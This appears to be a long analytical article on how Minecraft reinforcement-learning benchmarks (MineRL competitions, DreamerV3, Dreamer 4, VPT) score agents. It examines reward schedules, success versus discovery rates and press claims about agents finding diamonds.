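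Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in seven of its 1,000 episodes, and the success rates alone can't rule out that all seven came from chests. But Hafner and colleagues tested seven other agents in the same way, and none obtained a diamond in a combined 7,000 episodes. One was the original VPT model, which according to Baker and colleagues finds villages and takes rare items from their chests. If those agents had been getting diamonds from chests in more than about 0.04 per cent of episodes, at least one of them would probably have obtained a diamond. Unless Dreamer 4 opens far more chests than they do, it probably mined most of its diamonds.

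In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked a related possibility, that agents skip a milestone and obtain a later one by other means. They tested six language models that play through ready-made tools. A separate program, which the agents could not access, checked at least once per second of game time whether they were holding each item. A run counted as reaching the diamond if the agent had held one or achieved any later milestone, such as obtaining obsidian.

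Only one of the 600 runs counted as reaching the diamond without the agent ever holding one. Many runs never got that far, but the rates for the individual models imply that at least 300 did, so this was rare even among successful runs. Yi and colleagues also estimated how likely agents were to get from an iron pickaxe to a diamond within a fixed time. Requiring the agent to have held the diamond changed those estimates by at most 4.4 percentage points.

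This is good evidence that agents seldom skip the diamond, but it doesn't show where their diamonds came from, because a diamond from a chest counts as held. The result may also not hold for agents that train on the milestones. The language models did not learn from EviCraft's points and didn't know how many points each milestone gave, so they had no opportunity to discover a shortcut to more points.

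It is debatable whether taking a diamond from a chest should count against an agent. Looting villages is a normal part of Minecraft, and a person who found a diamond that way would say they had obtained one. Where the diamond came from matters only if it is supposed to show that the agent can complete the whole sequence from log to iron pickaxe.

### Early items and late items

Side routes to early items mainly distort the scores of weak agents, and the size of the distortion depends on the reward schedule. Under DreamerV3's schedule of one point per milestone, the fine-tuned VPT agent would average about 2.1 points, with 3 per cent coming from cobblestone, iron ore and ingots that it got without the proper tools. Under MineRL's schedule, it would average about 5.7 points, with 23 per cent coming from the same items. The share is larger because MineRL gives much larger rewards for later items,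 even when an agent gets them by accident. A stronger agent scores so much more by the normal route that these accidents hardly affect its total.

Late items are harder to obtain by accident, but agents obtain them so rarely that a few accidents could matter. Dreamer 4 obtained iron ingots in 39.5 per cent of episodes, so one looted ingot per 1,000 episodes would be negligible, but one looted diamond per 1,000 would be a seventh of its diamond total. Software faults could distort results more, since ending episodes too early might hide a large share of an agent's diamonds, and the furnace loop could produce almost any score. Success rates for each item would reveal the loop, because an agent can't legitimately earn hundreds of points without obtaining iron. They would not show whether a diamond came from ore or from a chest, but with only seven successful episodes, a person could watch recordings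 of them all.

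## From many episodes to one headline number: the MineRL leaderboard and DreamerV3

An agent's return varies a great deal from one random world to the next, so researchers average it over many episodes. The average is the number that appears on a leaderboard or in a table of results. If each item earns its reward once per episode, the average return is

$$\bar G = \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i\, p_i$$

where $w_i$ is the reward for item $i$ and $p_i$ is the item's success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent obtains it. The headline number is therefore a weighted sum of twelve success rates, and many different sets of rates give the same sum. The MineRL competitions and DreamerV3 used the same twelve items with very different weights. A middling MineRL score can come from an agent that occasionally gets far or from one that regularly gets halfway. DreamerV3's score hardly changes whether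 the agent finds diamonds or not.

### What the competitions tested

Each competition had two rounds. In the first, teams trained agents themselves and submitted them. In the second, the finalists submitted only their training code. The organisers ran it on their own machines, starting from a network with random weights, and scored the resulting agent. The final ranking therefore compared training methods rather than agents the teams had already trained.

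Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe the first year's limits in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Each entry had six days of computing and 8 million steps of play, and the organisers deleted any submitted file larger than 4 megabytes to stop entrants from including a trained network. In 2020 and 2021 the computing time fell to four days. Eight million steps are about 111 hours of play, or 444 full fifteen-minute episodes. Kanervisto and colleagues suspect that this was too little. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to craft a table, place it, look at it and then choose one particular action. It needs to do this only once per episode, so even an agent that never failed would get only a few hundred chances to practise.

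The organisers also changed the game between rounds. In 2019 they retrained the finalists' agents with textures that no team had seen and with altered actions. In 2020 they went further and encoded the agent's actions and inventory, but not its images, as lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). This prevented teams from programming rules such as "if you have four planks, make a table". For the final, the organisers changed both the encoding and the textures.

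The ban on reward shaping was also meant to encourage methods that would work outside Minecraft. The rules in Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, forbid an added reward for approaching things that look like trees, which relies on knowledge specific to Minecraft, but allow a "curiosity" reward for reaching any unfamiliar situation. They also forbid a hand-written rule that switches the agent from one behaviour to another when it has a certain item.

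The ban did not cover the organisers' own list of rewards, which contains much knowledge about Minecraft. The 2021 winners, a team from the Chinese company Tencent that competed as X3, used this list to design their agent. In *JueWu-MC*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2021) define a skill as anything that earns a reward. They cut the recordings of human play into stages according to these rewards, merging those that followed each other quickly, and trained a separate policy for each stage. A controller, also trained on the recordings, chose which policy to run based on the inventory. The best valid entry of 2020, described in *SEIHAI* (2021), also split the task along the item hierarchy, into five parts.

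In these entries the milestones served as reward and score, and they also determined how the agent divided up its task. The rules allowed this, and the method could work unchanged in another game if someone supplied a similar list of rewards. But a high score for such an agent is no evidence that it can work out useful intermediate goals for itself.

### Three years of scores

The table gives the best valid score in each final. The most an agent could average was 1,571 points.

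| Competition | Best valid score | Diamonds | Evaluation episodes | Steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | 0 | 100 | 8 million |
| 2020 | 39.55 | 0 | 200 | 8 million |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | 0 | 100 | 8 million |
| 2021, introductory track | 645.55 | 21 | 100 | No limit |

A team called cit-ec.de originally topped the 2020 leaderboard with 72.51 in the final, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules, according to Kanervisto and colleagues. That left HelloWorld, the team behind SEIHAI, with the top score of 39.55.

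The score depends on the rules as well as the method, and the rules changed every year, so the fall from 61.61 to 39.55 doesn't mean that methods got worse. All nine leading teams of 2019 had reduced the set of actions, for example by removing ones that human experts almost never used, and the 2020 rules prohibited doing this by hand.

It also depends on luck. A single episode in which an agent obtains all twelve items adds 15.7 points to an average over 100 episodes. An agent that did this once and got nothing in the other 99 episodes would have come sixth in the 2019 final and third in the 2021 research track. Conversely, an agent that finds a diamond in 1 per cent of episodes has a 37 per cent chance of finding none in 100. The lack of diamonds in 2019 therefore doesn't rule out that some agents could occasionally find one.

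Teams could submit several entries, and only the best one counted. This tends to push scores up, because the best of several noisy results is more likely to be a lucky one. Milani and colleagues also plot the most advanced item that each team obtained in any of the 100 episodes. The plot shows how far an agent got, which the average score doesn't, but not how often it got that far. The 2019 winner got to within one or two items of the diamond.

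### Two ways to score 77

Suppose one agent obtains every item up to the iron pickaxe in 14 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its average score is $0.14 \times 547 = 76.6$. Another agent makes a stone pickaxe in every episode, earning 67 points including the items before it, and adds a furnace in 30 per cent of episodes. Its average is $67 + 0.3 \times 32 = 76.6$. The two agents would tie on the leaderboard, but under DreamerV3's schedule of one point per milestone they would average 1.5 and 7.3.

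Either kind of agent could have produced the winning score of 76.97 in 2021, but the success rates show that the winner was much closer to the second. Kanervisto and colleagues plot the share of episodes in which the leading agents obtained each item, and point out a sharp drop at the wooden pickaxe for those in the research track. An agent of the first kind would show no such drop, because its rate would be 14 per cent for every item from the log to the iron pickaxe.

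Lin and colleagues report how often the winning agent completed each of seven stages, given that it had completed the one before. The rates are 92, 96, 96, 87, 46, 11 and 0 per cent. They report the same measure for SEIHAI. Multiplying an agent's rates up to a given stage gives the share of episodes in which it got at least that far.

| Stages completed | X3, 2021 | SEIHAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 64% |
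| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 39% |
| 4 | 74% | 33% |
| 5 | 34% | 8% |
| 6 | 4% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

The first kind of agent fails at once in 86 per cent of episodes, while X3's agent did so in only 8 per cent. The stage rates also limit how often X3's agent can have made an iron pickaxe. If the iron pickaxe were among the first five stages, the agent would have made one in about 34 per cent of episodes and scored at least 185 points, but it scored 77. The iron pickaxe must therefore come later, and the agent made one in at most 4 per cent of episodes. Those episodes can account for about 20 of the 77 points, and the other 57 or so came from episodes that ended before the iron pickaxe. This assumes that the stage rates and the final score come from similar episodes, but a moderate difference would not change the conclusion.

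The table also shows that most of the rise from 39.55 to 76.97 came from reliability. X3's agent completed four stages more than twice as often as SEIHAI, but it got further than SEIHAI in only one episode in 27. MineRL's steeply rising rewards were meant to favour agents that get close to a diamond over agents that reliably complete the early stages, but none got close, so agents in the research track competed mostly on reliability.

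### Taking apart the 645.55

The introductory track had none of these restrictions, and its winner, WinOrGoHome, obtained 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The diamonds contributed $21 \times 1024 / 100 = 215$ points, a third of its score. The other 430.5 points came from the eleven earlier items.

That is enough to estimate how often the agent made an iron pickaxe. The ten items before it are worth 291 points together. Even if the agent had obtained all ten in every episode, an average of 139.5 points per episode would be left over, and since an iron pickaxe is worth 256 points, the agent must have made one in at least 55 of the 100 episodes. An episode with an iron pickaxe normally contains all ten earlier items too and is worth 547 points before any diamond, so there can have been at most 78 such episodes. The agent therefore found a diamond in between 27 and 38 per cent of the episodes in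 which it had the tool to mine one. It failed at the search for diamonds more often than at any other single item, or nearly the most often, which the score of 645.55 alone does not show.

X3 came second in this track with 442.38 points. Kanervisto and colleagues write that its agent got an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and a diamond in 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic, those rates imply a score of at least 485, so they are probably rounded up or come from different runs.

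Luck probably contributed to the winning score. WinOrGoHome's final model averaged "above 560", and its best submission scored 645.55. With 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, the standard error of the average is at least 48 points, so a gap of about 85 is not surprising for the best of several attempts.

Luck does not explain the difference between the tracks, though. WinOrGoHome also entered the research track, where its agent learned only by copying human play and scored 22.97. The team's introductory agent scored 28 times as much. It learned by reinforcement over 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the research limit, with macro-actions and extra rewards that the team had designed. The organisers scored both agents with the same list of twelve items, so a MineRL score means little without the rules under which the team earned it.

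### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 belongs to neither track. Unlike nearly all the leading research entries, it trained without human recordings, but it had far more practice in the game and easier controls. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

The agent consists of three neural networks that train at the same time. The first, the world model, compresses each image and the accompanying readings, such as the inventory, into a code. It then uses that code and an action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The second, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given situation. The third, the actor, chooses actions.

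The actor trains on the world model's predictions. Starting from a moment in the agent's own recorded play, the world model predicts about 15 steps ahead while the actor chooses the actions. The actor then becomes more likely to make choices that led to more reward than the critic predicted. Fifteen steps is three quarters of a second of Minecraft, so anything further ahead, such as using a furnace, can affect training only through the critic's estimate.

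News reports emphasized this ability to imagine. In Scientific American, Hafner says the world model "equips the AI system with the ability to imagine the future". This is a fair description of training, but during play the actor picks each action directly, "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues write. The agent doesn't simulate a route to a diamond and then follow it. Training in imagination also centers on the milestones, because the only rewards the world model learns to predict are the twelve for items and the small ones for health.

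Hafner and colleagues give DreamerV3 a running record of the largest number of each item it has held, "to tell the agent which milestones it has achieved". WinOrGoHome also gave its introductory agent running totals of the items it had collected in the MineRL competition. A person playing Minecraft would have to remember whether they had already made a furnace in this world. DreamerV3 is given this information, which makes the rewards easier to predict. Its score is therefore not evidence that it can keep track of its own progress.

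### A score of 9.1 and hardly any diamonds

Hafner and colleagues chose their own measure for Minecraft, the average episode return after 100 million steps of training. At twenty steps a second, that is about 58 days of play. (The *Nature* paper says about 100 days, which doesn't fit the stated speed.) They compared DreamerV3 with three established learning algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, in the same environment and with the same rewards. They ran DreamerV3 with its default settings but tuned those of IMPALA and Rainbow for the task.

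The preprint by Hafner and colleagues gives average returns of 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. It also reports that DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in 0.4 per cent of episodes at the end of training. The *Nature* paper keeps the standard of 100 million steps, the twelve rewards and the main finding that DreamerV3 discovered diamonds in all ten training runs while none of the other algorithms ever did. It adds "to our knowledge" to the preprint's claim that DreamerV3 is the first algorithm to discover diamonds from scratch.

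Since each milestone earns one point, the diamonds contribute 0.004 to the 9.1. An otherwise equal agent that never found a diamond would also score 9.1, and one that found diamonds ten times as often would score 9.1 or 9.2. Under MineRL's schedule, the same 0.4 per cent diamond rate would add about four points, which is more than some teams scored in the finals.

DreamerV3's lead over IMPALA therefore comes almost entirely from earlier items. It obtained about two more of them per episode, a substantial difference given that IMPALA obtained seven. This is good evidence that DreamerV3 learns the task better, but the return does not support the claim that made it famous, that it can find diamonds. An algorithm could beat DreamerV3 on return, the measure its designers chose, by making iron pickaxes more reliably and never finding a diamond.

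The return of 9.1 is ambiguous in the same way as the 77 in MineRL. An agent would score about 9.1 if it always obtained the first nine items on the list and occasionally smelted an ingot, or if it obtained all eleven items before the diamond in 83 per cent of episodes and nothing in the others. The success rates for each item, which the researchers plot separately, are therefore more informative than the return.

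Rainbow's results show how much scores depend on the environment. As one of the organisers' baselines in the 2020 competition, it scored 0.42, so it earned the one point for a log in at most 42 per cent of episodes. In DreamerV3's environment, where it had readable observations, easier controls and 12.5 times as much training, it averaged more than half of the twelve milestones.

### Success rate and discovery rate

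The 0.4 per cent is a success rate, while "all ten runs" is a discovery rate, the share of training runs in which the agent obtains an item at least once. Both numbers describe the same agents, but they give very different impressions when read alone.

The two are connected by the number of attempts. If an agent has a probability $q$ of finding a diamond in each episode, the probability that it finds at least one in $n$ episodes is

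$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Episodes last at most 36,000 steps, so a run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,777 of them. If the success rate averaged only 0.1 per cent over the whole run, including a long early period when the agent could not find diamonds, the chance of at least one diamond would be 94 per cent per run, and the chance of a diamond in all ten runs would be about even. At an average of 0.4 per cent, a diamond in all ten runs would be practically certain. A discovery rate of 100 per cent is thus compatible with almost any success rate from about 0.1 per cent upwards. The discovery rate also rises with the length of training, even if the agent stops improving.

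The success rate is the better guide to what the trained agent can do. The agent finds a diamond in 0.4 per cent of episodes, or one in 250. Playing 250 episodes could take up to 125 hours, whereas an experienced person needs about twenty minutes to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that this leaves "a challenge for future research".

The discovery rate measures something narrower, whether an algorithm can find diamonds at all, and measures it quite well. If each of the other algorithms also had ten runs, each algorithm played at least 27,000 episodes without finding a diamond. An algorithm that succeeded in more than about one episode in 9,000 would probably have found at least one. DreamerV3's final success rate of 0.4 per cent is low, but it is at least 35 times as high as that, so its advantage over the other algorithms is not due to a few lucky episodes.

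The discovery rate also shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run, a common worry in reinforcement learning. But ten successes in ten runs don't prove that training always works, because a method that failed in one run out of four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of ten straight successes.

In the preprint, the main-text figure showed only the discovery rates, and the success rates were in the supplementary material. The *Nature* version shows both side by side for the last three items, which is a clear improvement, but most press coverage did not mention it. The article in *Scientific American* gives neither rate and reports that Dreamer takes about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. Nine days is actually the length of the whole training run on one graphics processor. On their project page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World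 Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues date the first diamond to 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. The agent completes those steps faster than real time because it plays 64 copies of the game at once.

### "Without being taught"

The *Nature* paper describes DreamerV3 as collecting diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula", where a curriculum is a planned sequence of training tasks that leads up to the hard one. Journalists put it more strongly. ZME Science asked readers to imagine doing the task "with zero guidance" and wrote that Dreamer began with only the game's rules and a goal. heise online's *Study* reported success "without any special training for the game".

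These phrases are wrong in different ways. DreamerV3 had to learn the rules of the game by playing. It had the equivalent of 58 days of training in Minecraft, though heise online may have meant that its designers had not adjusted the algorithm for the game. It also had guidance from twelve rewards.

In April 2025, suddenlybananas (2025) shared a news story on the forum Hacker News under the title *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*, and commenters soon objected mainly to the rewards. One commenter, 827a, argued that anyone who programs a reward for each necessary step is "teaching the AI how to do it". The same commenter called the paper's claim about curricula academic malpractice and said the only mitigating factor was that the paper admits to the rewards. Another, toxik, attributed the achievement almost entirely to engineering the environment and the rewards.

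The critics have a good point that the list guides the agent. The agent's inventory has entries for more than 400 kinds of item, and people who knew the route to a diamond picked out the twelve that lie on it. The agent can earn each reward only after obtaining the items before it, so the list leads it along the route even though nobody specified the order. Most people would say that someone who rewarded a dog first for going to the door, then for picking up the newspaper, and so on, had taught the dog to fetch it.

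Hafner replied in the discussion that Dreamer learns by interacting with the game, with no explanatory videos or text from the internet. He called the rewards sparse and said that there was "a lot it needs to discover by itself". This is also true, because the reward for a stone pickaxe arrives only once the agent has made one. It doesn't show that the agent needs a table, three cobblestones and two sticks, or how to find stone. A person who copies a recorded game gets all of this information from the recording.

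The comparison with the other algorithms supports Hafner's side. IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO had the same twelve rewards, the same controls and the same amount of practice, and none of them found a diamond. If the reward list accounted for nearly all of DreamerV3's success, as toxik suggests, they should have found some too, so the difference must come from the algorithm.

Because the comparison changes the algorithm and keeps the milestone rewards fixed, it can show that the rewards are not enough on their own, but not that DreamerV3 could succeed without them. Testing that would mean training DreamerV3 with a reward for the diamond alone, which would almost certainly fail because the agent would have no first diamond to learn from.

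The claim about curricula is harder to judge because the word has a narrow and a broad meaning. Hafner and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier project that used "adaptive curricula", in which the training tasks change as the agent improves. DreamerV3 had no curriculum in this narrow sense, since its task and rewards stayed the same throughout. In the broad sense, a series of rewards for steps of increasing difficulty does much of what a curriculum does. "Without human data" is similarly ambiguous. The agent saw no recordings of human play, but the choice of items came from human knowledge of the game.

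The researchers hid nothing, so accusing them of malpractice goes too far. They list all twelve items and their rewards in the paper, and they state the 0.4 per cent figure plainly in the preprint. The Scientific American headline says the agent taught itself to play, but the article explains that the rewards steered it towards actions more likely to lead to a diamond. The phrase "without being shown how to play" in the article's opening sentence is accurate, while "without being taught" is accurate only if rewarding each correct step doesn't count as teaching.

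## VPT: an agent paid for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe

OpenAI presented VPT seven months before DreamerV3. VPT used recordings of human play as well as item rewards, while DreamerV3's agent had twelve rewards and no recordings. VPT's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, one item beyond DreamerV3's diamond. Baker and colleagues trained several agents on the same rewards from different starting points, so their results show how much imitation contributed. They also gave human players the same goal. The best agent made iron pickaxes more often than the people did, but diamond pickaxes only about a fifth as often.

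### Getting key presses out of videos

Behavioural cloning needs a record of what the player did at each moment, but an online video shows only the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore first built an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's actions from the video. They paid freelancers 20 dollars an hour to play while a recorder captured the screen and the keyboard and mouse input, and trained the network on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

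The inverse dynamics model is given frames from after each action as well as before it, which makes the action fairly easy to infer. If the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left. An agent that copies people must choose its action without seeing later frames, so it has to guess what a person would be trying to do. On recordings it had not seen, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right and accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movement.

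The researchers then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A classifier removed segments that showed logos, the player's face or other modes of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model estimated the actions in this video, and the researchers trained a new network, the foundation model, to predict those actions from past frames alone.

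The foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the freelancers. It also swam, hunted animals and built pillars under itself to climb, none of which is on the list of milestones.

A further round of behavioral cloning used narrower datasets. The early-game model trained on about 3,000 hours of video, taken from the first five minutes of each recording whose description suggested a new world. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model, but showed no new skills. Another version trained on 420 hours of video of freelancers building houses, and it got further up the tech tree, making wooden and stone tools.

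Baker and colleagues chose the early-game model as the starting point for reinforcement learning in their main experiment, although the house-building model looks better judged by milestones. In preliminary runs, the house-building model learned faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron. The instructions to the house builders, which OpenAI's *Video-Pre-Training* (2022) reproduces alongside the released code, may explain the difference. They told players to build with wood, dirt and sand and to avoid stone, so these players had little reason to use a furnace.

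### The penalty for drifting away from human play

The reinforcement-learning stage used a network about half the size of the largest foundation model. Each episode lasted ten minutes, and the agent earned VPT's tiered rewards for each item. When the agent died, it lost everything it was carrying and came back to life near its starting point, and the episode continued. The agent played roughly 1.4 million episodes, or about 27 years of Minecraft, in six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) puts this at 230,000 hours of practice, compared with 1,400 for DreamerV3.

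Training on rewards can destroy skills that the agent has copied from people but not yet used. At the start, nearly all its reward comes from wood. Each adjustment that makes it better at chopping trees also changes the rest of the network, including what it learned about furnaces from videos. By the time the agent has iron ore, it may have forgotten how to smelt it.

Baker and colleagues countered this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

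$$L = \rho \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the fixed cloned policy, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and the sum runs over all actions $a$ in a given situation. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree. It rises most steeply when the policy in training has almost stopped taking an action that the cloned policy would sometimes take.

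Suppose the cloned policy opens the inventory 1 per cent of the time in some situation. If the trained policy does so 2 per cent of the time, the sum is about 0.003. If it does so one time in a million, the sum is about 0.082, or 26 times as much. The agent is therefore penalised much more for dropping a rare human habit than for making it more common.

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05 per cent after each round of training, reaching about 0.027 after some 4,000 rounds. By then the agent has had time to find the later rewards, and it can depart from human play where that brings more reward.

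The penalty also replaces the usual bonus for varied actions, which DreamerV3 uses in a mild form. That bonus makes an agent act more randomly when it finds no reward. Random mouse and keyboard actions almost never produce a new item, while doing what a person might do next has some chance of producing one.

### Four runs on the same rewards

| Starting point | Penalty | Average return | Furthest progress |
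|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model | No | 4 at most | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The network that started from random weights received the same item rewards as the others, so the rewards alone did not produce the skill in an agent using a mouse and keyboard.

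With cloning alone, before reinforcement learning, the early-game model could obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The run without a penalty never got beyond those four items, and its progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent got better at what already earned reward but, Baker and colleagues think, lost the skills it needed next. They tested five learning rates for this run and used the best, because at the standard rate the agent did not learn to collect logs.

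The agent that started from the foundation model regularly had both ore and a furnace but never learned to smelt the ore. Its training videos included people smelting, so Baker and colleagues suspect that it was too unlikely to try. Because it never made an iron ingot, the reward for ingots couldn't help it learn. The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so the early-game model had no new material, only more practice on the part of the game that mattered for this task.

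Each row of the table comes from a single training run. Baker and colleagues call this "non-ideal" but argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs. That argument is convincing enough for the random network, where the gap is enormous and has an obvious cause. The gap between 13 and 25 is less certain, because everything after the furnace depends on the agent smelting its first ingot more or less by luck, and a second run from the foundation model might have managed it. DreamerV3's designers reported diamonds in all ten of their runs, but nobody can tell from one VPT run how often the method would reach a diamond pickaxe.

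### Ahead of people until the last item

To see how well people do, Baker and colleagues asked their freelancers to start in a new world and make a diamond pickaxe.

| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |
| Diamond, among episodes with an iron pickaxe | About 25% | 26% |
| Diamond pickaxe, among episodes with a diamond | About 13% | 80% |

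In its announcement, OpenAI says the agent has a "human-level success rate" on all the items leading up to the diamond pickaxe. The figures support this claim, but it doesn't cover the pickaxe itself, which was the goal of the task.

The last two rows show that, once they had an iron pickaxe, the agent and the people found a diamond about equally often, so the agent's small lead on diamonds comes from making more iron pickaxes. After finding diamonds, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in only one case in eight, while people did so in four out of five.

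The freelancers and the agent played under slightly different conditions. According to OpenAI, the freelancers had twenty minutes, not counting time spent in menus. OpenAI also asked them not to look for villages, where chests can hold iron and diamonds, but the agent had no such rule. The paper calls the freelancers proficient, but the job advertisement said that experience with Minecraft wasn't necessary, so they may not have been experts.

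The item rewards probably explain much of the agent's lead over the freelancers on iron pickaxes. The agent had practised a ten-minute game over a million times and received a reward at each step toward a diamond pickaxe. The freelancers earned the same hourly wage whatever they collected, and they had less reason to hurry because they had twenty minutes.

The rewards are a weaker explanation for the failure at the last item, because they favor making the pickaxe. A diamond pickaxe earns 8 points, more than any other single item. An agent that already has three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table can earn those points within seconds, whereas earning the same amount from diamonds would require mining three more.

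The rewards do explain why the failure hardly affects the score. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the diamond pickaxe contributes about 0.2 of the 25 points. Raising that rate to the human 12 per cent, with everything else unchanged, would add less than one point to the average. As with DreamerV3's diamonds, someone who saw only the return would not notice whether the agent achieved its goal.

The ten-minute episode limit may explain some of the gap. An agent that finds its first diamond in the ninth minute may have no time to find two more and craft the pickaxe. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the released agent and found that a successful attempt takes between three and ten minutes. The upper end of that range is the episode limit, so some failed attempts may have been close to success.

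How much the time limit explains depends on which period the human percentages cover. Baker and colleagues report the share of people who had each item within ten minutes, and the 57, 15 and 12 per cent are probably those shares. If so, people faced the same limit as the agent, and most of those who got diamonds still made the pickaxe, so time is a poor explanation. If the percentages cover the full twenty minutes, people had ten extra minutes for the last step. Letting the trained agent play for twenty minutes would help settle this.

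The average return suggests that a shortage of diamonds is not the explanation, since the agent probably had the three diamonds a pickaxe needs more often than it made one. The items before the first diamond are worth 24 points in total, or about 23.3 on average for an agent that makes an iron pickaxe in slightly over 80 per cent of episodes. An average return of 25 leaves about 1.7 points, of which diamond pickaxes account for 0.2. At 8/3 points per diamond, the remaining 1.5 points amount to an average of nearly three diamonds in each episode that had any. This estimate is rough, and an average return of 24.5 would imply only two. A few episodes with many diamonds could also raise the average even if a larger number had just one.

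Wood may have been the scarcer material. Jucys and colleagues report that the agent chops four logs at the start of an episode, which make sixteen planks. A crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and the handles of four pickaxes use eleven, and the sixteen torches that earn reward use two more. That leaves three planks, one too few for a second crafting table. An agent that had left its table near the surface could not make a diamond pickaxe underground, however many diamonds it had. Baker and colleagues do not break down the failures, so this explanation is a guess, though the agent's habits with wood make it plausible.

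### Items the agent collected but did not use

Baker and colleagues mention that the trained agent rarely places its torches, burns coal in the furnace or gathers the spare logs, although VPT's schedule rewards all three items. The agent ignored the items' intended uses, apparently for different reasons.

Torches are the clearest example of an item the agent is rewarded for making but not for using. It earns an eighth of a point for each torch as soon as it crafts it, up to two points for sixteen. Placing a torch takes time and earns nothing. A high success rate for torches would therefore show that the agent can make them, but not that it uses them to light caves. It is unclear whether this is a weakness, because placing torches may not be worth the time in a ten-minute game where death does not end the episode.

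The agent's choice not to burn coal may even be a good one. Baker and colleagues saw it burn its wooden pickaxe instead, which they describe as an advanced technique. A wooden pickaxe is of little use to a player who has a stone one, while a piece of coal makes four torches, worth half a point together. Until the agent has all sixteen torches, it loses points by burning coal.

The spare logs are a different case, because the agent passes up a reward. The schedule gives 0.375 points for three logs beyond the five that its recipes need. Chopping them takes at least 180 actions, and at VPT's discount factor of 0.999 that delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about 16 per cent. The extra logs are therefore worth chopping only if the later rewards are worth less than about two points at that moment. In an episode that Jucys and colleagues plot, the agent got from the first tree to a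 stone pickaxe within about 1,000 steps, and the items it collected in that time alone are probably worth around three points after discounting. Unless the spare wood helps later on, an agent that maximises its reward should leave it. If the agent needed that wood for a second crafting table, it was giving up a distant reward for nearer ones.

An inventory count shows that an agent has had an item, but it shows that the agent used the item only if something later on the list depends on it. An agent with an iron pickaxe must have used iron ingots, unless it found the pickaxe in a chest. Nothing else on VPT's list depends on torches, so the other milestones can't be used to tell whether the agent does anything with them. The same is true of the last item on any list, which in the MineRL and DreamerV3 schedules is the diamond. VPT's extra item, the diamond pickaxe, tests whether the agent can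 use diamonds, and the agent usually failed that test.

The agent did learn useful habits that earn no reward directly. Baker and colleagues saw it mine in efficient patterns, explore caves and return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. These habits make the next reward easier to get, so it isn't surprising that training encouraged them. They show that the agent learned more than which items to collect. But the researchers observed these habits by watching the agent play and don't report how often they occur, so they are hard to compare with the measured success rates. For instance, an agent that reliably returned to its crafting table ought to have made more diamond pickaxes.

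### What others did with the models and recordings

OpenAI released the trained models, the environment and the freelancers' recordings, which let other researchers check the agent's behaviour. Jucys and colleagues measured about the same success rates as OpenAI had: 80 per cent for iron pickaxes, 20 per cent for diamonds and 2 per cent for diamond pickaxes. This confirms that the released agent plays as described, but because they tested the same network, it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same results.

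Jucys and colleagues also looked into how the agent keeps track of a task that lasts several minutes when it can see only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. When they cleared this memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and could not craft anything. With its normal memory, it attends most to the last few frames and to certain earlier ones, such as the moment when a block of stone broke. They suggest that the agent uses these frames to work out which stage it has reached, though they call this speculative.

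The VPT agent can get from an empty inventory to a diamond pickaxe with six seconds of memory, so it cannot be following a plan it remembers from the start of the episode. It can get through the whole list by recognising its current situation and doing what usually comes next. This is direct evidence that an agent can reach a long series of milestones without long-term planning of that kind.

In another experiment, they tested what the agent takes to be a tree by placing a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs and fencing it in with invisible blocks. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, apparently taking it for a tree trunk. The setup was contrived, and free villagers usually ran away before much happened. But the result shows a limit of the log milestone. In ordinary worlds, brown things under leaves are nearly always trees, so an agent that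 looks for those features collects logs just as well as one that can tell a trunk from a person.

Jucys and colleagues also gave the agent an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The reward for a diamond is about 21 times the reward for a log. The agent chose the tree in the first attempt and the diamond in the second. They rightly treat this as an anecdote, since two attempts are too few to show whether it prefers logs or diamonds.

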